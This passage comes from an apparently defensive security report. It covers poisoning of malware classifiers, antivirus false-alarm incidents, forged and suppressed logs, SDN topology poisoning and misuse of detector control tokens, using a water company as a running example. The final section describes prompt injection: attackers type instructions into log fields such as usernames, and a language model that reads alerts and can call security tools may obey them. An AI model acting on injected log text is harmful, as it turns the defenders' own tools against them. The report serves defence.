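| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 6.2% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0% | 56.4% | 50.1% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.6% |

With 1% poison, four of the five classifiers lost less than four percentage points at the strict setting. The neural network lost nearly 12, but its results varied so much between splits that the size of the loss is uncertain. At a false-positive rate of 1%, no classifier lost more than two points. The paper's introduction gives the loss from 1% poison as 15%, which matches none of these averages.

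With 1% poison, the false-positive rate rose by at most a third. In the worked example, that would add about 330 false alerts a day, compared with 9,000 for the tenfold rise assumed there. With 20% poison, the rate rose about sevenfold in the worst case, so a tenfold rise would require heavier poisoning or a more fragile detector.

### False alarms about one chosen app

Making a classifier flag a particular app takes far fewer files. Lan and colleagues generated slightly altered versions of TikTok's features, labelled them as malware and added them to the training set, leaving the real app unchanged. Five versions made up 0.015% of the training data. The table shows how often the trained classifier then flagged the real app.

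| Classifier | 5 versions, false-positive rate 1% | 5 versions, false-positive rate 0.1% | 100 versions, false-positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Drebin, gradient boosting | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Drebin, neural network | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| MalScan, random forest | 100% | 80% | 100% |

The 0.015% figure therefore holds best at the looser setting. A stricter threshold protected the linear classifier completely, even against 1,000 versions, but did little for the random forests. At the looser setting, the detectors caught almost the same share of other malware as before, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the poisoning. The evidence comes from a single app, and the researchers altered its features directly instead of building actual versions of it.

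This changes the ranking of routes for the water company. Thirty files on a scanning site are too few to affect a classifier's overall accuracy, but they might be enough to make it flag one program, such as the software engineers use to connect to the plant. The number of altered copies near the target probably matters more than their share of the whole training set. The attacker still needs the dataset builder to pick those files. If the builder samples one upload in 100, getting five into the training set would take about 500 uploads.

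### Why the tested defence cost too much

Lan and colleagues tested one defence, Deep k-NN, which compares each training example's label with those of its nearest neighbours (either 3 or 11) and filters out examples whose labels don't match. With 100 altered versions of TikTok in the training set and a false-positive rate of 1%, every classifier still flagged the real app at least 90% of the time. The altered versions lie close together and all have the same wrong label, so each one makes the others look correctly labelled.

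At the stricter setting, using 11 neighbours stopped the false alarm for gradient boosting and both random forests. But the filter also removed or distorted much of what those classifiers needed to learn. On clean data, the share of malware caught fell from 88.2% to 72.6% for gradient boosting, from 58.9% to 12.1% for the MaMaDroid forest and from 66.8% to 14.3% for the MalScan forest. Operators are unlikely to accept such losses in daily use to prevent a false alarm about one app.

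The researchers suggest some less demanding checks that they did not test. Altering an app invalidates its developer's digital signature, so a list of genuine signatures could protect some well-known apps. A dataset builder could also look for files with nearly identical features and opposite labels.

### Microsoft's false alarms in March 2013

On 6 March 2013, someone fed Microsoft's automated malware analysis systems hundreds of clean files containing fragments of antivirus detection patterns. The systems misclassified the files as malware and generated signatures that also matched genuine software. The next day, Microsoft's antivirus products began to flag a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a small utility as malware. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that the errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers and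 that Microsoft corrected them within eight hours.

This closely resembled the allergy attack that Chung and Mok had described seven years earlier. It is better evidence of harm than the VirusTotal ransomware uploads, because Microsoft traced false alarms to the planted files.

The attackers continued. In their slides *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, Batchelder and Jia (2013) count about 300 altered clean files by mid-April and some 2,000 junk files after that. Many antivirus companies shared the files with one another and wrote signatures for them. One partner's product raised a false alarm because of a signature it had copied. Two of the files reached a test set at AV-Test, a laboratory that rates antivirus products, where a product would have lost marks for correctly ignoring them.

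Microsoft responded by detecting such files automatically, requiring closer matches for one type of signature, and monitoring incoming reports for anomalies. It also wanted companies to attest to the origin of the samples they share. The attackers' motive remains unclear. Batchelder and Jia assumed that they were looking for weaknesses to exploit later, but a search of three months of records for such an attack found six suspicious events and nothing conclusive.

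Kaspersky Lab, the Russian antivirus company, had a similar problem in November 2012, according to its co-founder. Kaspersky (2015) writes in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* that over several months the company had received several dozen altered copies of popular programs, including the Steam games client, and stored them as malware. False alarms began only when the real developers released updates that resembled the stored copies. An investigator who examined only the uploads from the week the alarms began could easily have missed the cause.

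### Copied verdicts and the accusations against Kaspersky

A false verdict can spread without further help from an attacker if antivirus companies copy one another. Kaspersky Lab demonstrated this in early 2010, according to Securelist's *On the way to better testing*. Its researchers created 20 clean files, added fake detections for ten of them to the company's own product and repeatedly uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging those ten files. The researchers gave the files to journalists and blamed the copying on cheap product tests, which penalise any company whose verdict differs from the rest.

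ESET, a rival company, objected to the method. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) notes that several companies flagged only one or two of the files, and that aggressive automatic rules could explain some verdicts without any copying. Kaspersky's researchers had conceded that automatic rules probably contributed. Researchers from both companies agreed in a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, that false verdicts can spread from one vendor to another.

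Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, ran its own test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that it had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said openly that they were harmless. Seven products flagged them at once, and a week later half of the products did.

People who train classifiers on these verdicts usually require several engines to agree, but copying weakens that safeguard. When five engines flag a file, they may have analyzed it separately, or four may have copied one engine's mistake. Dataset builders can reduce the risk by rechecking the verdicts after a few weeks, since companies often withdraw false detections, and by having an analyst examine a sample of the files.

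In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees had accused Kaspersky Lab of secretly altering common software files and sending them to VirusTotal so that rivals, including Microsoft and AVG, would flag the originals as malicious (Menn, 2015, *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*). They also said that Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said that its one experiment, in 2010, had used harmless files and that it had published the results.

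Reuters followed up two weeks later with emails from 2009, attributed to Eugene Kaspersky, about using false positives against AVG. Kaspersky Lab replied that the emails might not be genuine. The report, which appeared in The Moscow Times as *Russia's Kaspersky Threatened to 'Rub Out' Rival, E-mail Shows*, acknowledges that the emails do not confirm that anyone attacked AVG. The method that the former employees described resembles the attack on Microsoft, but Microsoft had presented that attack at a conference in 2013, so the resemblance is weak evidence of who was responsible. Microsoft, AVG and Avast, which was also named as a target, declined to comment on who might have been behind the attacks.

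## Checking the interfaces that deliver data to the detector

A detector trained on perfectly labeled data can still fail if it receives forged or incomplete records. Suppose an endpoint agent, a monitoring program on one of the water company's laptops, records a sign-in. It sends the record to a forwarder, which collects records from many machines and passes them through an ingestion interface to a cloud service, where the detector scores them. Encryption usually protects each connection separately, so the forwarder and the cloud service handle the record unencrypted and could change or lose it.

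The receiver at each step needs to know four things about the records.

| What the receiver needs to know | What an attacker can do without that check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent a record | Forge records | Invented night-time sign-ins make a stolen account's activity look routine |
| Whether anyone has changed it | Alter records | An outside address becomes an inside one |
| Whether any records are missing | Suppress records | The intruder's sign-in never reaches the detector |
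| When the sender made it | Replay or delay records | Yesterday's quiet traffic covers today's intrusion |

A check may not be working even if the settings show it as on. CERT Coordination Center's *Fluent Bit contains five vulnerabilities* (2025) describes flaws in a forwarder used in many cloud systems. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-12969 Detail*, in some configurations with user authentication, one flaw made the forwarder accept records from anyone who could reach it over the network. These configurations were open "despite appearing secured", according to an announcement on the Openwall mailing list (2025). A second flaw let attackers imitate a trusted tag, the label that determines where a record goes, by guessing the first character of a key.

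Endpoint agents have had similar problems. Microsoft (2022) fixed a flaw in Defender for Endpoint that let attackers spoof information passing between the agent and its cloud service. SC Media's *Researchers uncover major flaws in Microsoft Defender* reports that the product's servers also ignored authentication headers, so someone who knew the identifiers of a machine and its organisation could upload false telemetry. Such identifiers often appear in logs and settings, which makes them a poor way to authenticate an agent.

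A false record can do damage twice. It misleads the current model only until true records return, but if it also enters the training set, weekly retraining on 30 days of data carries it into four or five successive models. Missing records can have a lasting effect too, because the model learns from a network that looks quieter than it is, and ordinary activity may set off alarms when the records come back. (The falsified sensor readings in the industrial experiments relied on both effects.)

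### False maps in software-defined networks

In a software-defined network, a central program called the controller sets how switches forward traffic, using a map of the network that it builds from messages. If the map is wrong, the controller may route traffic through an attacker's machine or around a sensor meant to monitor it. A detector that uses the map to determine what is normal for a machine's location would also make mistakes.

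The controller learns where a computer is when a switch receives a packet that matches none of its rules and forwards it to the controller. To find links between switches, the controller sends probes. For example, it gives switch A a probe labelled "switch A, port 2" to send out of that port. Switch B receives the probe on its port 1 and returns it to the controller, which concludes that a link connects the two ports. The controller reads the start of the link from the probe's contents and infers the end from whichever switch returned it.

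In 2015, Hong, Xu and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Network Visibility in Software-Defined Networks* that an attacker who controls an ordinary computer on the network can falsify both parts of the map. If the computer sends packets with a server's hardware address, the controller records that the server has moved and redirects its traffic to the attacker. The attacker can also create a false link by forging a probe or relaying a genuine one between switches. In their tests, a false link let them read other users' traffic. In another test, the false link made a real port look redundant, so the controller shut it down. They found these weaknesses in all eight open-source controllers they examined.

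The TopoGuard defence tests whether a reported network change is physically plausible. Before a computer moves, its old port should report a disconnection, and after the move, nothing should answer at the old location. For links, TopoGuard checks a signature on each probe and tracks what is attached to each port. If a port has carried traffic that only a computer would generate, such as a request for a website's address, the controller shouldn't accept a link there.

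The signature shows that nobody has changed the probe, but it doesn't reveal whether someone has relayed the probe unchanged to the wrong switch. TopoGuard's record of ports is meant to catch this, but it fails if the attacker's computer sends no ordinary traffic. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such a computer looks to the controller like part of a cable. They expect its user to notice that it has stopped working normally, which seems optimistic for an unattended server.

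Later attacks came from the switches and from the controller's own side. *Manipulating OpenFlow Link Discovery Packet Forwarding for Topology Poisoning* (2024) describes one in which a malicious application, or a second controller in the same cluster, adds forwarding rules that send probes to the wrong switch. Chen, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Software-Defined Networking Link Discovery with Dynamic Randomization*, compare the existing defences, including these three types:

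| Attack | Signed probes | Measuring probe delays | Comparing the map with observed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer forges a probe | Works | Works | Works |
| A switch forges a report of a probe | Fails | Works | Works |
| A computer replays an old probe | Works if the signature changes over time | Works | Works |
| A switch relays a genuine probe to another switch | Fails | Fails | Works |
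| An application or second controller changes the forwarding rules | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Signing messages works worst when the attacker controls a switch or part of the control system, because the network already trusts messages from those components. Comparing the map with observed traffic works better, but it requires constant monitoring, which is hard to scale.

Chen and colleagues propose making the probes hard to recognise. Their controller randomises the probes' contents and keeps a private record of where it sent each one. It sends obvious decoys alongside probes that resemble ordinary traffic. It changes the map only when repeated results agree. In tests on a network with 252 links, the system defeated all the attacks in the table and detected a malicious relay in a median of 4.06 seconds. It added 13 percentage points to average processor use. The design still assumes that the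 main controller is trustworthy.

### Microsoft's missing logs

Records can also disappear by accident. Late on 2 September 2024, some of Microsoft's internal monitoring agents began failing to upload logs. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, which draws on Microsoft's preliminary review, the company triggered the bug while rolling out a fix for another. Engineers detected the problem on 5 September but took another two weeks to introduce a partial workaround. Some of the records were permanently lost. The gaps affected sign-in logs from Entra, Microsoft's identity service, and data sent to Sentinel, its tool for collecting and searching security logs.

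Customers had little chance of noticing, because the services kept running and logs kept arriving, just fewer of them. In a notice quoted by Business Insider, Microsoft told customers that the problem was unrelated to any security compromise. A listing of the notice, cloudscout.one's *MC903318* (2024), gives its creation date as 3 October, a month after the losses began. Only global administrators and designated privacy readers could open the notice. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it had informed all affected customers, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and heard nothing.

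If the water company's detector had trained on these logs, about 17 of the 30 days in its training window would have had incomplete logs by 19 September, and it would have retrained at least four times before the notice appeared.

A longer gap followed from 17 February to 17 November 2025, when some Entra sign-ins did not reach Defender for Cloud Apps, a Microsoft product that looks for suspicious use of cloud services. Microsoft disclosed this on 16 March 2026, three and a half months after deploying a fix. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) points out that the product learns what is normal from past activity, so the gap could have skewed its baselines, and advises customers to watch for unusual numbers of false alarms or missed attacks. This time the records survived in Entra, so a customer who regularly compared the two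 systems' counts could have found the gap months earlier.

### Malware that hides chosen log messages

Attackers have deliberately suppressed records. *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025), a report from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, analyses malware from victims' Cisco firewalls. In May 2025, Cisco investigated the attacks, which hit several government agencies, according to Security Affairs' *UK NCSC warns that attackers exploited Cisco firewall zero-days*.

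The attackers' earlier malware, LINE DANCER, switched off a firewall's logging completely while they worked. Its successor, LINE VIPER, suppresses only certain messages, including those that record the opening and closing of connections, so an operator who checks only that the firewall is still sending logs would see nothing wrong. Checks run on the firewall itself don't help much either, because the malware can return the fingerprint of the legitimate firmware when an administrator uses a built-in command to verify the running code.

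NCSC does not describe the effect on learned detectors. A detector that counts connections from the firewall's log would probably miss the intruder's connections at first. If the suppression continued, later models would train on the incomplete log.

In another recent case, reported by Cisco's threat research group, Talos, attackers exploited a flaw in the controllers of Cisco's SD-WAN system, which manages connections between an organisation's sites. Talos found evidence of activity going back to 2023. NSA's *Exploitation of Cisco SD-WAN appliances* (2026), a joint advisory with agencies from four other countries, confirms that the attackers added a rogue peer, a device that the network accepted as one of its own. Talos lists log files of two bytes or less among the possible signs of compromise. The advisory recommends sending logs to a remote server, where an intruder on the controller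 can't simply erase them.

### Five checks, and what gets past them

An operator can introduce the following five checks in the order listed. The first three protect records on their way to the detector, and the last two help when the sender is compromised or a fault goes unnoticed.

1. Give every sender its own credential, and have the ingestion interface identify the sender by that credential instead of the name written in the record. If all the laptops share one key, a thief who takes it from one laptop can forge records from any of them. With separate keys, the thief can impersonate only that laptop, and the operator can cancel its key without disconnecting the rest. It is also worth sending a test record without a credential to make sure the interface rejects it, as the Fluent Bit flaw shows. This check misses anyone who steals a valid key or gets a rogue device enrolled. Talos therefore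 advises comparing each new peer's address, role and connection time with the organisation's inventory and planned maintenance.

2. Have the sender sign each record when it creates it. The detector's operator can then tell if a forwarder or storage service has changed the record. The signature needs to cover the sender's name and the time as well as the contents, or an attacker could attach a genuine event to the wrong machine. A valid signature doesn't make the contents true, however, and signatures alone don't reveal that a record is missing or that someone has sent an old one again.

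3. Number the records and send regular heartbeats, which are short messages showing that a sender is still working. If records 1041, 1042 and 1044 arrive, one is missing, and if 1042 arrives twice, the second may be a replay. A heartbeat that includes the latest number also reveals losses at the end of a sequence. Prompt alerts matter because a disconnected machine may store its records for only so long. Microsoft warns that one of its agents can use up to 10 GB of disk space while disconnected and eventually deletes old data. Numbering misses events that never became records. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering Agent Logging Gaps In Copilot Studio* (2026) found that a Microsoft service for building AI agents had failed to log certain administrative actions for about four weeks in 2025, so there was nothing to number.

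Customers who can't see a provider's numbering can make harmless test events and check that they all arrive. If a fault loses 10% of events at random, the chance that at least one of 24 hourly test sign-ins goes missing is 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92%. If the fault affects only one kind of event, the tests can detect it only if they include that kind.

4. Compare each important sender with an independent sensor. A firewall infected with LINE VIPER could pass the first three checks, because it has a valid key and can sign and number whatever messages the malware lets through. A separate sensor on the cable beside it would still record the connections missing from its log. The sensor needs its own credentials and its own route to storage, preferably under different administrators. Some differences are normal, since two devices may count connections differently, so the operator first has to measure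 how much they usually disagree. The comparison misses activity that the second sensor can't see, such as a program running inside a laptop. It also fails if the same fault affects both sources, which could have happened to a customer comparing Entra logs with Sentinel in September 2024.

5. Keep new records in quarantine before using them for training. The detector can score them immediately, but they enter the training set only after a delay, perhaps two weeks, during which the operator can remove any that fail the earlier checks. Quarantine does nothing about the immediate effect of a false record, and it makes the detector slower to adapt to concept drift. Two weeks would have been long enough for Microsoft's engineers, who noticed the 2024 fault within three days, but not for customers who first heard about it a month after it began. No practical delay would have covered the nine-month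 gap in 2025. The operator therefore also needs to store each record's sender and arrival time with it, so that a later discovery leads to a specific set of records to remove.

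## Securing the interfaces that control detectors and networks

An intruder who can't falsify a detector's records may still be able to control it. When one of the water company's analysts silences a false alarm or disconnects an infected laptop from the network, the security product's web page sends a request to a control interface. A program can send the same request directly if it presents a valid token, a string of characters that works like a password, so anyone who steals the token can send the request too.

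| Command | Ordinary use | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Change the alert threshold | Keep the number of alerts manageable | Raise it until an intrusion causes no alert, or lower it to flood the analysts |
| Add an exclusion, which makes the detector ignore a folder, account or address | Silence a known false alarm | Hide a folder of attack tools |
| Stop a sensor | Maintenance | Leave a machine unmonitored |
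| Isolate a machine from the network | Contain an infection | Cut off the analysts or the plant's engineers |
| Send rules to firewalls | Block a hostile address | Open a way in, or block customers |
| Start retraining | Adapt to concept drift | Train on poisoned records before anyone reviews them |
| Replace the model | Install a better version | Install a backdoored one, or bring back an old one that misses the attack |

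MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, covers several kinds of command, including those that stop security services or change their configuration. Unlike poisoning, such a command takes effect at once and doesn't depend on what the model learns. It is also easier to reverse, if somebody notices the change.

### Why a more accurate model doesn't help

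The share of malicious events that an operator actually stops is roughly

(1 − e) × r × c,

where e is the share of malicious events that fall under an exclusion, r is the share of the remaining events that the model catches, and c is the share of those catches that lead to a response that works. (This assumes that the excluded events are no easier or harder to catch than the others.)

In the first section's worked example, the detector catches 95 of 100 malicious events. If 80 of those events come from one server and an attacker excludes that server from monitoring, the detector catches only 19 of the 100 (0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19). Replacing the model with one that catches 99% raises this to 19.8. If the attacker can also cancel every response, c is zero, and the operator stops none of the events even though every remaining alert is correct.

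Running a trusted holdout set through the model alone won't reveal this, because exclusions usually sit outside the model. The harmless test events that reveal missing logs can help if the operator also checks that each one produces an alert and the expected response.

### The usual failures

The security non-profit OWASP publishes the API Security Top 10, a list of common weaknesses in APIs. Several entries in the latest edition, from 2023, apply directly to detectors.

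Broken authentication means the interface doesn't properly verify who is sending a request. Cloudflare's *What is the OWASP API Security Top 10?* explains that attackers can then impersonate the API's users. On a detector's control interface, an attacker could add an exclusion under an analyst's name.

An interface with broken authorisation may identify the sender but doesn't check what that sender is allowed to do. SC Media repeats OWASP's example of a carmaker whose app accepts a vehicle's identification number without checking who owns the car. Anyone who reads the number through the windscreen can unlock and start the car. A detector has the same flaw if a customer of a shared monitoring service can change another customer's thresholds by editing an identifier in the request. OWASP has a separate entry for interfaces that fail to restrict commands, such as one where an account meant for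 reading alerts can also stop a sensor.

Excessive privileges are harder to find by testing and have no separate entry on the list. The interface checks the token correctly, but the token permits almost everything, perhaps because someone gave a reporting tool administrator rights to get it working quickly. An auditor has to compare each token's rights with what its owner needs.

Forgotten endpoints are API addresses that still accept requests although nobody maintains them. Palo Alto Networks mentions test versions, outdated interfaces and connections to other companies' products that no one tracks centrally. The water company might protect its detector's current interface carefully while the previous version still accepts exclusions with an old password. Radware's *API Security in the Cloud*, a summary of NIST's guidelines on protecting APIs, also warns that undocumented interfaces go unmonitored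 and delay the discovery of breaches.

### Botnets and the Wazuh flaw

Wazuh is a free monitoring platform in which agents on individual machines send data to a central manager for analysis. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-24016* (2025), an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, versions from 4.4.0 up to but not including 4.9.1 handled some API data unsafely, which allowed an attacker to run code on the server.

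Sources differ on what access an attacker needs to exploit CVE-2025-24016. Wazuh's own statement, *Addressing the CVE-2025-24016 vulnerability*, says the attacker needs administrator-level API credentials and network access to the API. The original advisory, quoted in Help Net Security's *Unpatched Wazuh servers targeted by Mirai botnets (CVE-2025-24016)* (2025), warns that in certain configurations a compromised agent is enough. The difference matters to operators because an organisation with hundreds of laptops has hundreds of agents, and some of them are bound to be poorly protected.

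Wazuh released the fix in October 2024, and the flaw became public in February 2025. Later that month somebody published a working demonstration. *Two Botnets, One Flaw* (Lefton and Messing, 2025) reports that one botnet began trying to exploit the flaw in March and another probably did so in May. Both tried to install variants of Mirai, malware that mainly takes over networked devices such as routers. Their requests used the same login as the public demonstration, so they would presumably have failed on servers where that login wasn't valid.

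Lefton and Messing, of the internet company Akamai, saw all this on honeypots, not on real Wazuh installations. Wazuh's investigation found no affected customers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) nevertheless added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 10 June 2025 and set a deadline of 1 July for dealing with it, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2025-24016 (GCVE-0-2025-24016)* (2025).

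An attacker who used the flaw to run code on the manager could have changed its rules, deleted alerts or created false ones. Nobody has reported such tampering, and the botnets seem to have wanted only another machine to infect. Wazuh considers the overall risk limited because an attacker needs both a stolen or default password and an exposed API. That is reasonable for a well-run server, but botnets can try default passwords across the internet with little effort.

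Operators had about five months between the fix and the first recorded attempts. Wazuh recommends updating, changing default credentials and keeping the API off the internet. NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, advises limiting access to essential, trusted clients. This advice still applies, as Action1's *CVE-2026-25769* describes another critical Wazuh flaw, which now has a patch and public attack code but no confirmed attacks.

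### A machine that only looked isolated

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint's agents regularly poll Microsoft's cloud service for commands. InfoGuard Labs' *Analyzing and Breaking Defender for Endpoint's Cloud Communication* (2025) found that the service ignored the tokens sent with these requests. As with the product's earlier false-telemetry flaw, an attacker needed only the identifiers of a machine and its organisation, which ordinary users of the machine can read.

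An intruder with the identifiers could collect a command before the agent did, and the service would not send it again. In a test, the researcher Manuel Feifel intercepted a command to isolate a machine and returned a false report. Defender's portal then listed the machine as isolated, although it was still on the network. An intruder could also plant malicious files in the evidence that analysts request from a suspect machine, and an analyst might well open them.

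Feifel reported the findings to Microsoft in July 2025. Microsoft rated them low severity and did not commit to a fix. Between July and 10 October, its servers began to rate-limit at least some of these requests, but tokens for another part of the system still worked after three months. On 13 October, Harris (2025) reported in *Alleged Microsoft Defender Flaws Remain Unpatched, Enabling Authentication Bypass And Malware Uploads* that the researchers still considered the flaws unpatched.

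Feifel's objection to Microsoft's rating seems right, at least for isolation. The rating is understandable because the attack doesn't help anyone break in; the attacker must already have reached a machine or learned its identifiers some other way. But operators isolate machines because they think somebody has broken in, so the attacker will often meet that condition by the time operators need the command.

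A researcher produced the false monitoring in this case during a test, and InfoGuard Labs reports no attacker using the method. An operator can guard against it by checking each isolation outside the portal, such as at the nearest firewall or switch. If traffic is still passing between the machine and anything except the security service, the portal's isolation status is wrong.

### Stolen tokens and other incidents of 2026

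Companies often give outside services tokens to their systems, and an attacker who steals those tokens from a service gets access to all of its customers' systems. Anodot, a business analytics company, suffered such a theft in spring 2026. The security company Mitiga reported that Anodot's public status page listed all its data collectors as down on 4 April. Three days later, reports emerged that attackers had used tokens stolen from a software provider to take data from multiple companies, according to RH-ISAC's *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers*. Most of the thefts targeted accounts at Snowflake, which stores data for other businesses. Snowflake confirmed unusual activity affecting a small number of customers and said nobody had breached its own systems.

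The video site Vimeo was among the victims. The Record's *Video site Vimeo blames security incident on Anodot breach* (2026) includes a statement from Vimeo that the attackers had reached technical data, video titles and some customers' email addresses. Vimeo disabled all of Anodot's credentials and removed the connection between the two systems. The known damage was theft, and there is no sign that anyone falsified monitoring data. The outage on 4 April interrupted data collection, but it isn't clear whether the attackers caused it. If the stolen tokens had also carried the right to edit a customer's security settings, the attackers could have changed those settings.

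On 11 March 2026, attackers wiped thousands of devices at Stryker, an American medical technology company, using a legitimate command in Microsoft Intune, which lets administrators manage an organisation's devices remotely. UC Today's *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* cites researchers who think the attackers probably stole credentials or extended the rights of an account they already had. Intune isn't a detector, but its wipe command is similar to mass isolation and much harder to undo. The available accounts mention no falsified monitoring. But wiping a laptop removes its security agent, so Stryker probably also lost some of its ability to monitor the attack.

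Attackers sometimes need no credentials. Cisco's Secure Firewall Management Center controls an organisation's firewalls from one place, and a flaw in its web interface let anyone who could reach the interface take complete control without logging in (Help Net Security, *Cisco FMC flaw was exploited by Interlock weeks before patch (CVE-2026-20131)*). Cisco disclosed the flaw on 4 March 2026, but AWS's *Amazon threat intelligence teams identify Interlock ransomware campaign targeting enterprise firewalls* dates the first attacks to 26 January, more than five weeks earlier. The Stack points out that Cisco has been more cautious and refers to "attempted exploitation".

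Whoever controlled the console could have rewritten the rules across a company's firewalls or turned off their logging. Amazon's researchers recovered much of the gang's toolkit but describe no tampering of this kind. They found a script that erased logs every five minutes, but it ran on relay servers that the gang had set up to hide its location, so it isn't evidence of tampering with victims' records.

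### One token or three

Suppose the water company runs a program that handles routine alerts at night. (A language-model agent could hold the same token.) The program adds an exclusion when an alert matches a known false alarm and isolates a machine when an alert matches known malware. Its token never expires. It carries the right to read alerts, edit exclusions and isolate any of the company's 600 computers. Someone who copies the token from the program's settings file could:

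- read every alert, and so learn which of their actions the detector has noticed;
- exclude their own tools, or delete old exclusions so that thousands of known false alarms return;
- isolate all 600 computers, including the analysts', which would take ten minutes at one request a second;
- try an attack technique, see whether it raises an alert, exclude it if it does, and carry on until nothing does.

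The last of these is probably the worst, because the thief sees every reaction of the model and can change the settings to suit. Sceptics about attacks on detectors point out that an outsider rarely sees how the model reacts, but that objection doesn't apply here.

The company could instead divide the work among three programs, each with its own token and running under its own account on its own server. The tokens that allow changes would work only on the 550 ordinary office laptops among the 600 computers.

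| Token | What a thief could still do | What a thief could no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Read alerts | Learn what the detector has noticed, and notice when the analysts are closing in | Change any setting or isolate any machine |
| Add exclusions for office laptops | Hide tools on a laptop | See whether the exclusion worked, delete old exclusions, or hide anything on servers or plant machines |
| Isolate office laptops | Cut off 550 laptops in about nine minutes | Cut off the plant or the analysts, or reconnect an isolated machine |

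Splitting the token into three makes it more likely that at least one will be stolen. If each server has a 2% chance of losing its token in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least one rises from 2% to 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. The chance of losing all three falls to 0.02³, or 8 in a million. Real thefts are not independent, since an intruder who reaches one server has a better chance of reaching the next, and the benefit disappears if somebody stores the three tokens in one file. The split still looks worthwhile because each theft does much less harm, although the isolation token remains dangerous.

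### What the controls cost

Token controls don't protect against a flaw like Cisco's, which bypasses the login. The remedies are to patch quickly and to keep the management interface off the public internet. Both take work, and remote administrators will need a protected connection. In this case, only restricting access could have helped before 4 March.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. A 90-day token stolen at a random moment has 45 days left on average, while a one-hour token has 30 minutes. They don't help much if the intruder stays on the server that requests new tokens, and they don't help at all if the receiving service ignores tokens, as Defender's did. They also make the water company depend on the service that issues tokens. If that service fails, the company can't isolate anything, so it needs an emergency credential in a safe. It also needs a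 list of every token it has given to outside companies, so that it can cancel them as quickly as Vimeo did.

Least privilege means giving each account only the rights it needs. After the Stryker attack, CISA (2026) advised organisations to limit both the actions a role can take and the users and devices it can act on. Microsoft suggests first listing the roles that are broad and permanent, according to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*. Narrowing these roles takes time and will almost certainly break something, such as an integration that restores a backup model once a year and won't show up in a month of usage logs. Organisations therefore have to test their rarely used emergency commands after removing any rights.

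CISA also recommends that a second administrator approve sensitive changes such as wiping devices, and the same rule suits exclusions and mass isolation. Delaying an exclusion by a day only means reviewing a known false alarm a few more times. Isolation is more urgent, and at night perhaps neither of the water company's two analysts is awake. The company could let the program isolate a single office laptop without approval and require two people to isolate a large group of machines or any machine in the plant. The approver should see exactly what will change and needs a separate account, so that a thief with one analyst's password can't also approve the request.

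Requiring approval can block a malicious change, but it leaves the attacker's access in place. Adlam's *AI-Assisted Intrusion* describes an intrusion in which a rule protecting a code repository blocked a malicious change to a company's cloud set-up. The attacker had already stolen cloud keys, and blocking the change did not disable them. If an exclusion is refused and nobody remembers requesting it, analysts should therefore cancel the token used for the request and look for other compromised tokens.

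Rate limits reduce the damage an attacker can do with the isolation token. With a limit of five laptops an hour, cutting off all 550 would take 110 hours instead of nine minutes, and the analysts would have time to step in. But the limit also slows a justified response. If malware spread to 50 laptops in one evening, the program would take ten hours to isolate them, so two people have to be able to lift the limit quickly. Rate limits do little to prevent the misuse of exclusions, since an attacker may need only one.

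Finally, the company needs an audit log that records which credential made each change, when, from where, and what the setting was before. The credential that edits exclusions must not be able to edit this log, and neither should the detector's administrators. After the Interlock attacks, AWS similarly recommended storing logs centrally, separate from any system an attacker might compromise. The company will have to pay for a second system, preferably under a different administrator, and for somebody's time to read the entries. To reduce the reading, it can send every new exclusion, threshold change and model replacement straight to both analysts. A buyer should ask about this log specifically, because OWASP's 2019 list included insufficient logging and monitoring but the 2023 list does not, so a supplier can pass a review against the current list without keeping a usable record of who set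 the detector to ignore certain activity.

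## Language models that read alerts and call security tools

The water company's night-time program can handle only alerts of a kind it already recognises. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to respond to whatever text it receives, could handle the rest by summarising the log lines around an alert, sorting the alert as benign or malicious, or recommending a response. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) describe a common design in which software fetches a batch of logs or alerts and puts them into the model's prompt, the text it works from, together with the request.

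Some systems also let the model act. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) describe one they built. Its model reads an incident and returns an analysis with a list of actions, such as blocking an address or disabling a user. Other software turns each action into a command, and an agent on the affected machine runs it.

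Anyone who sends traffic to a company can write text into its logs. For example, the logs record the username typed in a failed sign-in and the page requested from a web server. Unlike a conventional detector, a language model reads these fields alongside its own instructions and may follow an instruction that an attacker typed as a username, which researchers call prompt injection. If the model can also use a control interface, one misleading record can lead to a harmful command without the attacker having to steal an access token.

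An attacker can reach the model by three routes:

| Where the attacker puts the text | Access it takes | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A record that the model analyses | The ability to send traffic | While the record is in the prompt |
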